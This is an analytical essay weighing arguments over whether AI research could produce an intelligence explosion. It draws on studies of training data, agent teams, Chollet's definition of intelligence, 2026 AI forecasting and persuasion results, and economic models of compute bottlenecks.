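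Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, doubts the timetable. He says the knowledge needed for AI research is partly in people's heads and partly in studies that nobody has done yet. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he suspects it would take months to collect enough material, and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, reports a similar shortage now. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs experts in such attacks, and few are available to hire.

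Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has made arguments for both sides. Transformer quotes him as expecting models to need vast numbers of examples from human experts in every field. But in an essay that Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* discusses, he predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today. He expects this once AI is as good as the best people at AI research, a field where he says results are unusually easy to check.

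The shortage McIntyre describes doesn't contradict Davidson's argument, because it is evidence about how companies make environments today, while Davidson's argument is about what later systems could do. But Davidson's argument needs the stronger assumption. *Absolute Zero* shows that a model can write its own exercises when a machine can mark them. An environment for training a lawyer would also need a way to tell good advice from advice that only sounds good, and nobody has a program that does this as reliably as an interpreter runs code.

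### Better data or better models

If data is the important part of a machine's environment, it would help to know how much recent progress came from better data and how much from better designs. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tried to measure this for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict very large amounts of text. They took the model-building methods and public text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on many combinations of the two, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

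Switching from 2019 data to 2025 data reduced the computing power a model needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12. Newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On this measure, better data contributed about three times as much as better designs.

Patel and Han report that the two changes together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate savings would give. They still found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, meaning that neither needed the other to raise test scores. The split may be different in leading systems, though, because the largest models in the study used less than a millionth as much computing power. Patel and Han warn that large models may be less sensitive to the quality of their data, and that new designs mattered mainly because they made very large models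 possible.

Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of the progress that people had credited to better algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued this, but found signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, including the methods that made reinforcement learning work for language models.

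This result may support Chollet less than it first appears to. Changing the training data did more than changing the models, but most of the newer datasets came from the same scrape of the web. Researchers had extracted the text more cleanly and filtered it better, for instance by training a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that machine-learning researchers could do this without being expert in anything else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that automated researchers could make such gains too, by training on different data and seeing which works best. If Patel and Greenblatt are right, data did limit the models, but intelligence could ease that limit.

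Filtering could push back the limit on training data only so far, because the web is finite. After that, progress would depend partly on synthetic data, which is text that AI systems write for other AI systems to learn from. Patel now lists better synthetic data among researchers' main improvements, but he and Han did not test synthetic data, and they call it a crucial open question.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that he ignores the hardest part of improving a system automatically. Somebody first has to define a measure of success on which the system can't score higher without getting better at the intended task. Turning a vague aim into such a measure takes data and environments, and Wu thinks this is most of the work of building an AI with general abilities.

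Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He argued that real improvements in learning show up on many measures at once. For example, engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for images.

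His own study gives Wu some support. He and Han couldn't rank the collections of text by how well models predicted one fixed sample, because each model had learned from different text, so they had to choose a set of benchmarks instead. On these, models trained on a varied 2020 collection that included scientific papers, patents and legal opinions did worse than models trained on the 2019 collection of web pages. He and Han suspect that the specialist material was of little use for multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A different test might have reversed the ranking, and an automated researcher that relied on this one would have learned to discard that material.

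Patel's strongest point is that a machine doesn't need a perfect measure. Human researchers have never had one, so they use many imperfect measures and notice when a score no longer means much. Testing whether AI systems can notice this is harder than testing whether they can raise a score.

### The same model with different software

People also surround a model with software called a harness, which passes it information, carries out its decisions and manages what it keeps in working memory. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

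These scores are some of the best recent evidence for Chollet's side, and they come from a series of tests that he started. Astra's network was the same both times, but a better harness removed nearly all of its failures. Someone who saw only the first score might have thought that Astra needed a better network. The comparison can't show how much the network mattered, however, because that would also require testing a weaker model with the better harness.

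It is also hard to say whether the harness is outside the mind. Software that controls what a model remembers falls somewhere between a person's notebook, which is clearly outside the mind, and a person's memory, which is clearly inside it. Engineers can often train a later model to do the same job internally. A harness is also quick to change, unlike a harvest or a human childhood. People at OpenAI designed this one, but writing software is one of the things AI systems do best, so an AI could plausibly improve its own harness much sooner than it could build its own laboratory.

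### Whether many copies amount to a culture

A machine could also try to replace human company with copies of itself. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI systems were like cavemen because they worked alone and had no civilisation. Anthropic made a similar comparison in a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025). It argued that cooperation has increased the capability of human societies far more than changes in individual intelligence have. This is nearly the same as Chollet's view of people, but Anthropic uses it as a reason to expect more from machines.

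The chess game that Yudkowsky cites against the power of crowds was less one-sided than he makes it sound. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played as a team over the internet against Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world. They had a day to vote on each move and debated it in a public forum that Kasparov could read. He won after four months and 62 moves, but said he had never put so much effort into a game. Nearly all the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, but together, with good advice from a few strong players, they came close to a draw.

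The crowd therefore did much better than its average member, but not better than the best individual. Voting may explain part of this, since a vote can pick the best idea anyone has had but can't combine two half-finished ones. Copies of an AI system can exchange long messages in seconds, so they avoid the slow speech that Yudkowsky blames for the crowd's defeat. But the people who played Kasparov had studied different openings and made different mistakes, while copies of one model start with the same knowledge.

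Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) reviews what is known about large numbers of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, working in parallel. He concludes that adding agents mostly increases speed and helps much less with problems that were too hard before, where the gains shrink quickly or stop. Most models of an intelligence explosion make very different assumptions. In one by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers, and in one by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research effort makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

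Economists often describe such returns with a power law, in which output grows as the number of workers raised to some exponent. The table shows what different exponents imply. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Toby Ord of Oxford University puts the exponent for groups of one recent OpenAI model between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as for human teams.

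| Exponent | Agents needed to double the output of one | Output of 10,000 agents compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 630 times |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 | 6.3 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 2.5 times |

Ord's figures are about getting the same work done sooner. For harder problems, Naam thinks the best evidence points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps only as much as going from 10 to 100. He says such returns are too weak to sustain a runaway loop, but admits that few experiments have used large teams and that the returns may improve.

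OpenAI's best-known success shows how hard it is to separate speed from ability. In September 2026, the company announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If Ord's exponents applied to that work, a single agent would have needed between one and six years, assuming it could have solved the problem at all. Brown said he had no evidence that all 10,000 agents were necessary, and that he would give the teamwork less than 10% of the credit. He gave most of it to the model itself, which fits poorly with the view that brains matter less than working with others.

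Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit Naam's view. According to Understanding AI, performance improved most when the number of agents rose from one to ten. A team of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time.

Smaller studies suggest that the kind of task matters more than the size of the team. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments in which researchers kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same and changed how agents worked together. Teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, but 39% to 70% worse at planning in the video game Minecraft, where each step changes the conditions for the next. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that on reasoning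 problems a single agent usually did at least as well as a team with the same computing power, because a team loses information whenever one member hands work to another.

There are exceptions, some of them large. In *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice*, Bai (2026) reports an experiment by Anthropic in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while identical agents working separately found 21. Anthropic says this kind of search suits a group because it divides into many independent parts, but the agents can still specialise and learn from one another. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which a team of agents completed a task that a single agent never finished, however long it had. If results like these turn out to be common, Naam is wrong to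 think that greater numbers bring little except speed.

Groups of agents can also fail in familiar ways. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes 50 agents that had three hours to build a civilization. After zombies killed many of them on the first night, the agents dropped most of their plans and became cautious. Four agents then spent 11 minutes deciding who should be in charge of fertilising a single block of wheat. Thomson Reuters' *flag game building better agent teams* describes a game in which agents had to pool what each knew about a flag. The researchers it quotes expected larger groups to do better, but found that accuracy eventually fell as groups grew.

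Cultures build on their own discoveries, but none of these teams had long to do so. In Joseph Henrich's model of how people copy skills, from the debate about Tasmania, the number of learners also has only a logarithmic effect, but a large enough population still improves in every generation, without limit. A test that gives a team of agents one task measures something like a single generation. Weak returns on that task don't rule out steady progress over a thousand rounds, though steady progress alone would not be an intelligence explosion.

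Henrich's model also requires learners whose results vary. Copies of one AI system may vary too little, and Understanding AI warns that they may be prone to groupthink. Developers could train the copies differently or give them different experiences, but the copies would then have to share what they had learned, since copying alone would no longer do this.

Such a culture may start in AI research. Agents that run experiments on how to train AI don't become more intelligent themselves, but their results can help make the next model more intelligent, and copies of that model can continue the research. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the speed of this process depends both on the amount of research effort and on how quickly people and machines get better at using a lot of it at once. Brown doesn't expect groups of agents to make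 AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he thinks a threefold increase is possible.

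## How close human thinking already is to the best possible

AI systems that do AI research could far surpass people only if human intelligence is far below the best possible. Chollet has argued since March 2026 that it may already be close. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in posts quoted at length in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. Chollet compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, because builders can always add another floor to a tower, but nobody can do much to improve a ball that is already almost perfectly round.

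### Intelligence as efficient learning

The image comes from a definition that Chollet published seven years earlier. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates intelligence from skill. A program may play chess brilliantly because its programmers built in what it needs, or because it has practised for millions of games. Neither shows that it could learn an unfamiliar game quickly. He therefore measures how efficiently a system turns what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since into new skill. With simpler symbols than his, the formula is

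I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × G / (P + E)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | The system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks |
| ω | How much we value skill at the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| Σ | A sum over every course of training that brings the system to that level |
| p | The probability that the system gets that course of training |
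| G | How much the task requires the system to generalise, from 0 to 1 |
| P | The share of the solution that the system has at the start, from 0 to 1 |
| E | The relevant information that the system receives in training and that is new to it |

Chollet measures G, P and E against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. G is zero if the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works in the test. In his example, a system has to label points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true", so the shortest rule is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails on the test point −0.1, which is also "true". A system that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly.

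To see where the limit comes from, suppose that Anna and Ben learn a card game for which G is 0.5. Each starts with a tenth of what they need, so P is 0.1. Anna takes in every relevant fact the first time, so she receives the other nine tenths once, and her E is 0.9. Ben misses a lot. Whatever he failed to take in is still new to him when he hears it again, so his E is 1.9. They end up equally good at the game, but their efficiency differs:

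Anna: 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5

Ben: 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25

Nobody who starts where Anna did can do better than she does. The part of the solution that she lacked had to come from experience, and she needed none of it twice. (The limit is less strict if the game has several good strategies, because a learner might find one that takes less information.)

Intelligence in this sense is a ratio with a maximum value. A learner at 90% of the maximum can improve by only about 11%, while a learner at 1% can improve a hundredfold. How much people can improve therefore depends on how close they already are to the maximum. Nobody can work that out from the formula, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet estimates that smart people "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet", but this is his judgement and not a measurement.

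The answer also depends on the choice of tasks. Chollet says that an evaluation of human-like intelligence should count only the tasks that matter to people. Evolution and culture have prepared people for such tasks, so people would probably look efficient on them. He presents his definition as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the only correct one.

### Speed, memory and tools

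Chollet's definition of intelligence leaves out learning speed, computing power and energy use, though he mentions them as other kinds of efficiency that one could add. Two learners could be equally intelligent by his measure even if one took an afternoon to learn what took the other ten years. So even if people are close to the limit on this measure, a machine might achieve far more than they do.

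Chollet accepts part of this. He writes that machines will have advantages besides intelligence, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he argues that people can mostly get these from external tools, such as notebooks and computers.

Towell considers this the weakest part of the argument. A notebook stores information, but the person still has to think about it a few items at a time, with a limit that Towell puts at about seven. Suppose a problem involves 500 quantities and the answer depends on how they act together in groups of three. There are 20,708,500 such groups. Someone who spent a minute on each would need more than 170 years of ordinary working days, and writing everything down would barely help.

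A computer could check them all in seconds, which supports Chollet, but only if somebody can tell it what to look for. People couldn't do this in Towell's example of predicting a protein's shape, which depends on how its many parts affect one another. They worked on it for decades with supercomputers before DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins well.

Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people use, and that it learned from protein structures that people had measured. But if a learning machine counts as a tool, his answer means only that people can match machines by using them, which doesn't show that machines have little to add. Limiting the answer to tools without AI would make it a stronger claim, but AlphaFold would then be a counterexample.

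Towell agrees with Chollet that people learn very efficiently from few examples, and cites ARC, the puzzle test that Chollet published with his definition of intelligence. People scored about 85% on it when AI systems scored much lower. AI systems have since closed that gap, and GPT-6 Astra has scored nearly perfectly on the much newer ARC-AGI-3 with a suitable harness. But these scores don't show whether people or AI systems learn more efficiently. Chollet argues that enough training data can make a system skilled even if it learns inefficiently, and language models are trained on far more text than any person could read.

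### A measure of achievement

A different measure has a ceiling too. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V.

The sum runs over all these environments. V is how well the agent can expect to do in one of them, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth. Because simple environments count for more, some agents average higher than others, unlike in the no-free-lunch theorem. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

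The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Hutter acknowledges that this upper limit seems to make an intelligence explosion impossible, but he gives two reasons to doubt that conclusion. Among very capable agents, a tiny difference in score might determine which of them survives or gains power. The choice of scale is also partly arbitrary. A chess program's progress looks limited if its score rises from 0 towards 1, but the same progress goes to infinity if we measure it as 1/(1 − score). Hutter finds the original scale more natural, so he doesn't think rescaling produces a real explosion.

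Because of the weights, a small difference in score could matter. If two agents do equally well everywhere except in one environment with a 30-bit description, their scores differ by at most about a billionth. But if they live in that environment, one may be helpless and the other very powerful.

Hutter suspects that people are far from the top of this scale but admits that he can't rule out that they are near it. Behaviour that looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible once researchers understood what people were trying to achieve, so people may be better at reaching their goals than they seem. Still, he knows of no good argument that people are near even the limit of what biology allows.

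Chollet and Hutter therefore agree that intelligence has an upper bound, although Chollet measures learning and Hutter measures achievement. They disagree about how far humans are from that bound. We can't settle this with either formula, but in particular fields we can compare people with machines, or with the best result possible given the role of chance.

### Errors that no forecaster can avoid

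The argument for a nearby ceiling is easiest to state for forecasting. Suppose that an event has a true chance of 0.7, and that nobody could know anything more about it. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of

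0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

A forecaster who says 0.6 can expect a score of 0.22. In general, the expected score is 0.21 plus the square of the difference between the forecast and 0.7.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Part due to the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The 0.21 is irreducible error. Nearly all the error of the person who says 0.6 comes from chance, so a superintelligence would score only slightly better. On any one question, chance moves the gap between the two forecasters' scores by about 0.09, while the average gap is 0.01, so we would need more than 300 unrelated questions of this kind to be reasonably confident about which forecaster was better.

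But error may be irreducible only given the information a forecaster has. Suppose that a set of local polls, which most people haven't seen, would move the estimated chance of the event to 0.9 half the time and to 0.5 the other half. The average is still 0.7, but someone who reads the polls can expect a score of 0.17 instead of 0.21. Finding and understanding more information can therefore reduce an error that looked like pure chance.

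Smith quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who writes that a more intelligent reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". Smith adds that even unlimited data might not be enough, because some systems are chaotic. If a small error in measuring such a system doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days.

Some problems of pure calculation have a similar limit. A Noahpinion reader observed that finding the perfect answer to many planning problems takes exponentially more computing as they get larger. If each extra delivery on a route doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more deliveries. Other readers replied that a good approximation is enough for many such problems, and that programs regularly solve very large examples of some of them exactly.

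### Why chess was different

A chess player can see the whole position, and the rules leave nothing to chance, so better thinking could prevent any mistake. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The best chess programs are rated roughly 3,600 on lists that compare programs with one another. The two scales don't match exactly, but a 700-point rating gap would mean that the program could expect to score more than 98% in a match.

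Chess also shows how easily people can misjudge how close they are to the best possible play. In the 1920s the world champion, José Raúl Capablanca, feared that the best players would soon understand the game so well that they would nearly always draw. He suggested playing on a larger board, but players were nowhere near that point. Computers have since worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and in some of these the win takes more than 500 moves.

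Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that few real-world tasks are like chess. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that many important tasks have a high irreducible error and that people are "essentially near that limit". They chose forecasting and persuasion to test this. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction about persuasion.

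### Forecasting in 2026

For a while, the evidence supported them. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters beat AI entrants by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, on the scoring system used in those comparisons. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In March, the "superforecasters", a group chosen for their past accuracy, were also ahead on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

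Then the gap closed quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

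Both results have weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared the latest AI systems with forecasts the superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. People today might do better, partly because they can use AI for research. ForecastBench is also only partly about geopolitics. Epoch AI explains that some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, while software generates others from databases on armed conflict, the economy and share prices.

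A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the recent tournament successes are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". One of the hundreds of entrants has to finish first, and over a single season luck plays a large part in which one does.

The Cup result therefore doesn't meet the terms of the prediction. Its questions covered many kinds of event, not just geopolitics. The AI competed against whoever entered, not a trained team with tools, and finishing first doesn't show that it won by a meaningful margin. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025, because trained people no longer have a clear lead over AI.

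We should expect AI to match the best people whether or not human thinking is close to the limit. AI will then stop improving if people are near that limit and keep improving if they aren't. We can't tell which is true from the 2026 results, but we could from results over the next few years if someone keeps testing AI against current teams of people.

One finding suggests that there is little room for improvement on questions that many people have already studied. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested, human or machine, had clearly beaten that price. Among those with enough settled questions to judge, 442 had done worse than someone who copied it. A market price combines the opinions of many informed people, so this is roughly the result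 we would expect if a team were near the limit. But AI systems also trade on these markets, so the price no longer reflects only what people can do.

The developers' profits suggest the opposite. One of the people behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would be hard to do if prices were always right. But a trader can choose which prices to bet against, while ForecastBench scores every answer. We also hear about this return because it was exceptional, the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, had a more ordinary return. Its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June, according to Hindustan Times.

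The machines may have equalled the best people without having better judgement, by using speed and capacity, which Chollet says people can mostly get from tools. Telling the Future says that AI still has worse judgement than people but can do in half an hour the research that would take its writer a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

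People are also still ahead in some kinds of forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts consider AI worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Conditional questions matter more for decisions than simple predictions do.

### Persuasion in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction was about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had already found that AI beat ordinary people and leading competitive debaters at changing people's attitudes in conversation. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted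 attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (margin of error about ±1.6), almost twice as much as the canvassers did.

The researchers also tested whether people would give to a charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points, and the AI raised them by an estimated 16.6 to 26.0 points. People rated the AI higher on all seven methods of persuasion the researchers asked about, including how well it explained what a donation would achieve.

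These results meet two of the terms, since the canvassers were trained and the AI outperformed them by a meaningful amount. They don't clearly meet the third, because giving to charity costs money but isn't usually against a person's interests, and most donors are glad to have helped. A fair test would need to get people to do something they would regret, such as handing over a password, and researchers can't easily arrange that without harming them. The canvassers also worked alone and had to type, though much of their experience was probably in speech. A team with good tools might have done better.

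The exact prediction still stands, but the reason for it is now much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor made it because they thought people were already close to the best possible performance. If a machine can have almost twice the effect of experienced professionals in a text conversation, those professionals weren't close to the limit of what text can do. Irreducible error was always a better argument for a limit on forecasting than for one on persuasion. Chance decides many elections, which limits how accurately anyone can forecast them, but it isn't obvious what would set a similar limit on how convincing an argument can be.

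### If individual intelligence does level off

Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously, and suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person if he recommended a film. Perhaps nobody can be much better at recommending films than the most thoughtful people already are. Smith also gives three reasons why machines could transform the economy even if none ever became much more intelligent than a person.

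The simplest is that people can build more machines. The number of human minds depends on births, which are falling, but a company can add AI workers by investing in data centres and robots. One reader objected that investment in any kind of machinery eventually stops being worthwhile, because returns fall and the equipment wears out. Smith agreed and doesn't expect output to grow without limit, but he does expect each person to end up with many more machines, as happened in the industrial revolution.

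Smith also thinks AI could learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says no single employee knows how the company does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread across the workforce. An AI given recordings from cameras, gloves and sensors throughout a factory might work out such tricks and suggest improvements. A reader replied that recordings show what people do but not why. Smith conceded that the idea is speculative.

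Smith's last reason is that some regularities may be too complicated for any person to understand or explain, but still usable by a machine. He calls these "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation with little success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone having found the rules. Smith suggests that parts of economics and physics may be similar. One of his readers objected that engineers already use control systems to manage many things they don't fully understand, by measuring errors and correcting them. Smith answered that such methods never produced a machine that could talk.

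The first two reasons are compatible with Chollet's claim, since they depend on numbers and on the ability to process a lot of data. The third is harder to reconcile with it, and Smith says that Chollet is wrong if cloud laws exist. People can share only what they can grasp and put into words, so more people or better notebooks wouldn't reveal a pattern that no one can grasp. Language is an odd example of such a pattern, however, because people master it as children even though they can't state its rules. Protein folding is a better example, because people couldn't state its rules and couldn't predict how proteins fold without them.

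## What more thinking achieves when experiments and tools stay fixed

Suppose a machine thinks much better than people do but has only the laboratories, computers and data that people already have. Chollet expects it to achieve little more than we do, and Yudkowsky expects it to achieve far more. Economists have a standard formula for how much one input helps when the others stay fixed, and it reduces much of this disagreement to a question about one number, which researchers can try to measure.

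### How easily thinking can replace other things

Let *Y* be output, such as the research results that a laboratory produces in a year. Let *B* be the amount of thinking that goes into it and *E* everything else, including experiments, tools and data. Both are 1 today. The formula is

Y = (½Bʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The two halves give the inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is 2 and thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about 2% more thinking per experiment. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, but output approaches √(B × E) as σ approaches 1.

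The table shows what happens to output if thinking increases and *E* stays at 1.

| σ | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

For example, when σ is 0.5, r is −1, and 100 times the thinking gives 1/(½ × 1/100 + ½) = 1.98. There is always a ceiling on what more thinking can achieve when σ is below 1, and none when σ is 1 or above. Chollet's factory, where a faster conveyor belt achieves nothing, is the extreme case in which σ is 0.

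The ceiling also depends on the weights. If thinking had a weight of 9/10 and everything else 1/10, the ceiling for σ = 0.5 would be 10 instead of 2. So a low elasticity implies a ceiling, but that ceiling could still be high.

### A thousandfold speed-up

Chollet writes that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster. They would live in a simulated world with computers but couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology. Their computers would seem very slow, so they would have to choose smaller experiments. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might be 50 times faster, while computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's researchers by at most a factor of 5.

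If progress grows as a power of speed, these guesses imply exponents of

ln 50 / ln 1,000 = 0.57 for researchers, and

ln 5 / ln 1,000 = 0.23 for computers.

Making researchers ten times faster would then make progress 3.7 times faster, while making computers ten times faster would make it 1.7 times faster. Chollet's claim implies an exponent near zero for researchers, which means that making them faster would barely speed up progress.

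Yudkowsky gives no data for either number. Even if the factor of 50 is right, it doesn't show what would happen at other speeds. The table compares his exponent with the first formula, with σ set to 0.5 and the weight of thinking set to 98%.

| Speed of researchers | Progress if it follows a power law | Progress if it has a ceiling of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 8.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 50 times | 48 times |
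| 1,000,000 times | 2,500 times | 50 times |

Both versions fit his guess, and both contradict Chollet, since 50 times the present pace is a year's progress every week. But only the power-law version allows progress to keep accelerating as the researchers get faster.

### When every test takes a fixed time

Luuk simulates a researcher with many ideas to test, most of them useless. With probability β the researcher picks the best available idea, and otherwise picks one at random. More intelligence raises β but doesn't make tests any quicker.

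Suppose that one idea in ten is useful. A researcher with a β of 0.1 then picks a useful idea 19% of the time, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A researcher with a β of 0.9 picks one 91% of the time, and so makes progress 4.8 times as fast. If useful ideas become rarer, this advantage rises towards 9, the ratio of the two β values, but never exceeds it.

Even a perfect researcher has to wait for results. In Luuk's simulation, a perfect researcher needed about 9 units of time to finish when a test took 1 unit, and 902 when a test took 100. Slow approvals also reduced the benefit of intelligence. In a digital setting, the researcher with a β of 0.9 was 8.6 times as fast as the one with a β of 0.1, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed permission.

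Luuk's ceiling depends partly on how he defines intelligence. Since β can't exceed 1, someone who starts at 0.1 can improve at most tenfold, but nobody knows what value a human scientist would have. The simulated researchers also can't find a quicker test or use one test to answer several questions, as good experimenters often do.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research. In their model, *B* is the work of researchers and *E* is the computing power available for experiments. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

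They inferred the elasticity, σ, from prices. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily use computing in place of people, they should have bought much more of it per employee. This approach gives a σ of 2.58, which means that a large supply of automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate in which *E* is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than pay, even though computing became cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If σ is zero,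 extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data.

| Data | σ if *E* is computing power | σ if *E* is large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes these checks as qualitatively similar. Yet a ceiling appears at values below 1, and the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, with a margin of error that includes 1. So even the more favourable version doesn't reliably rule out a ceiling.

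A larger problem with the data is that Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Either estimate could be wrong if the real fraction changed, though not if it was simply a constant other than a third. The assumption also implies that no company ever changed how many large experiments it could run, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

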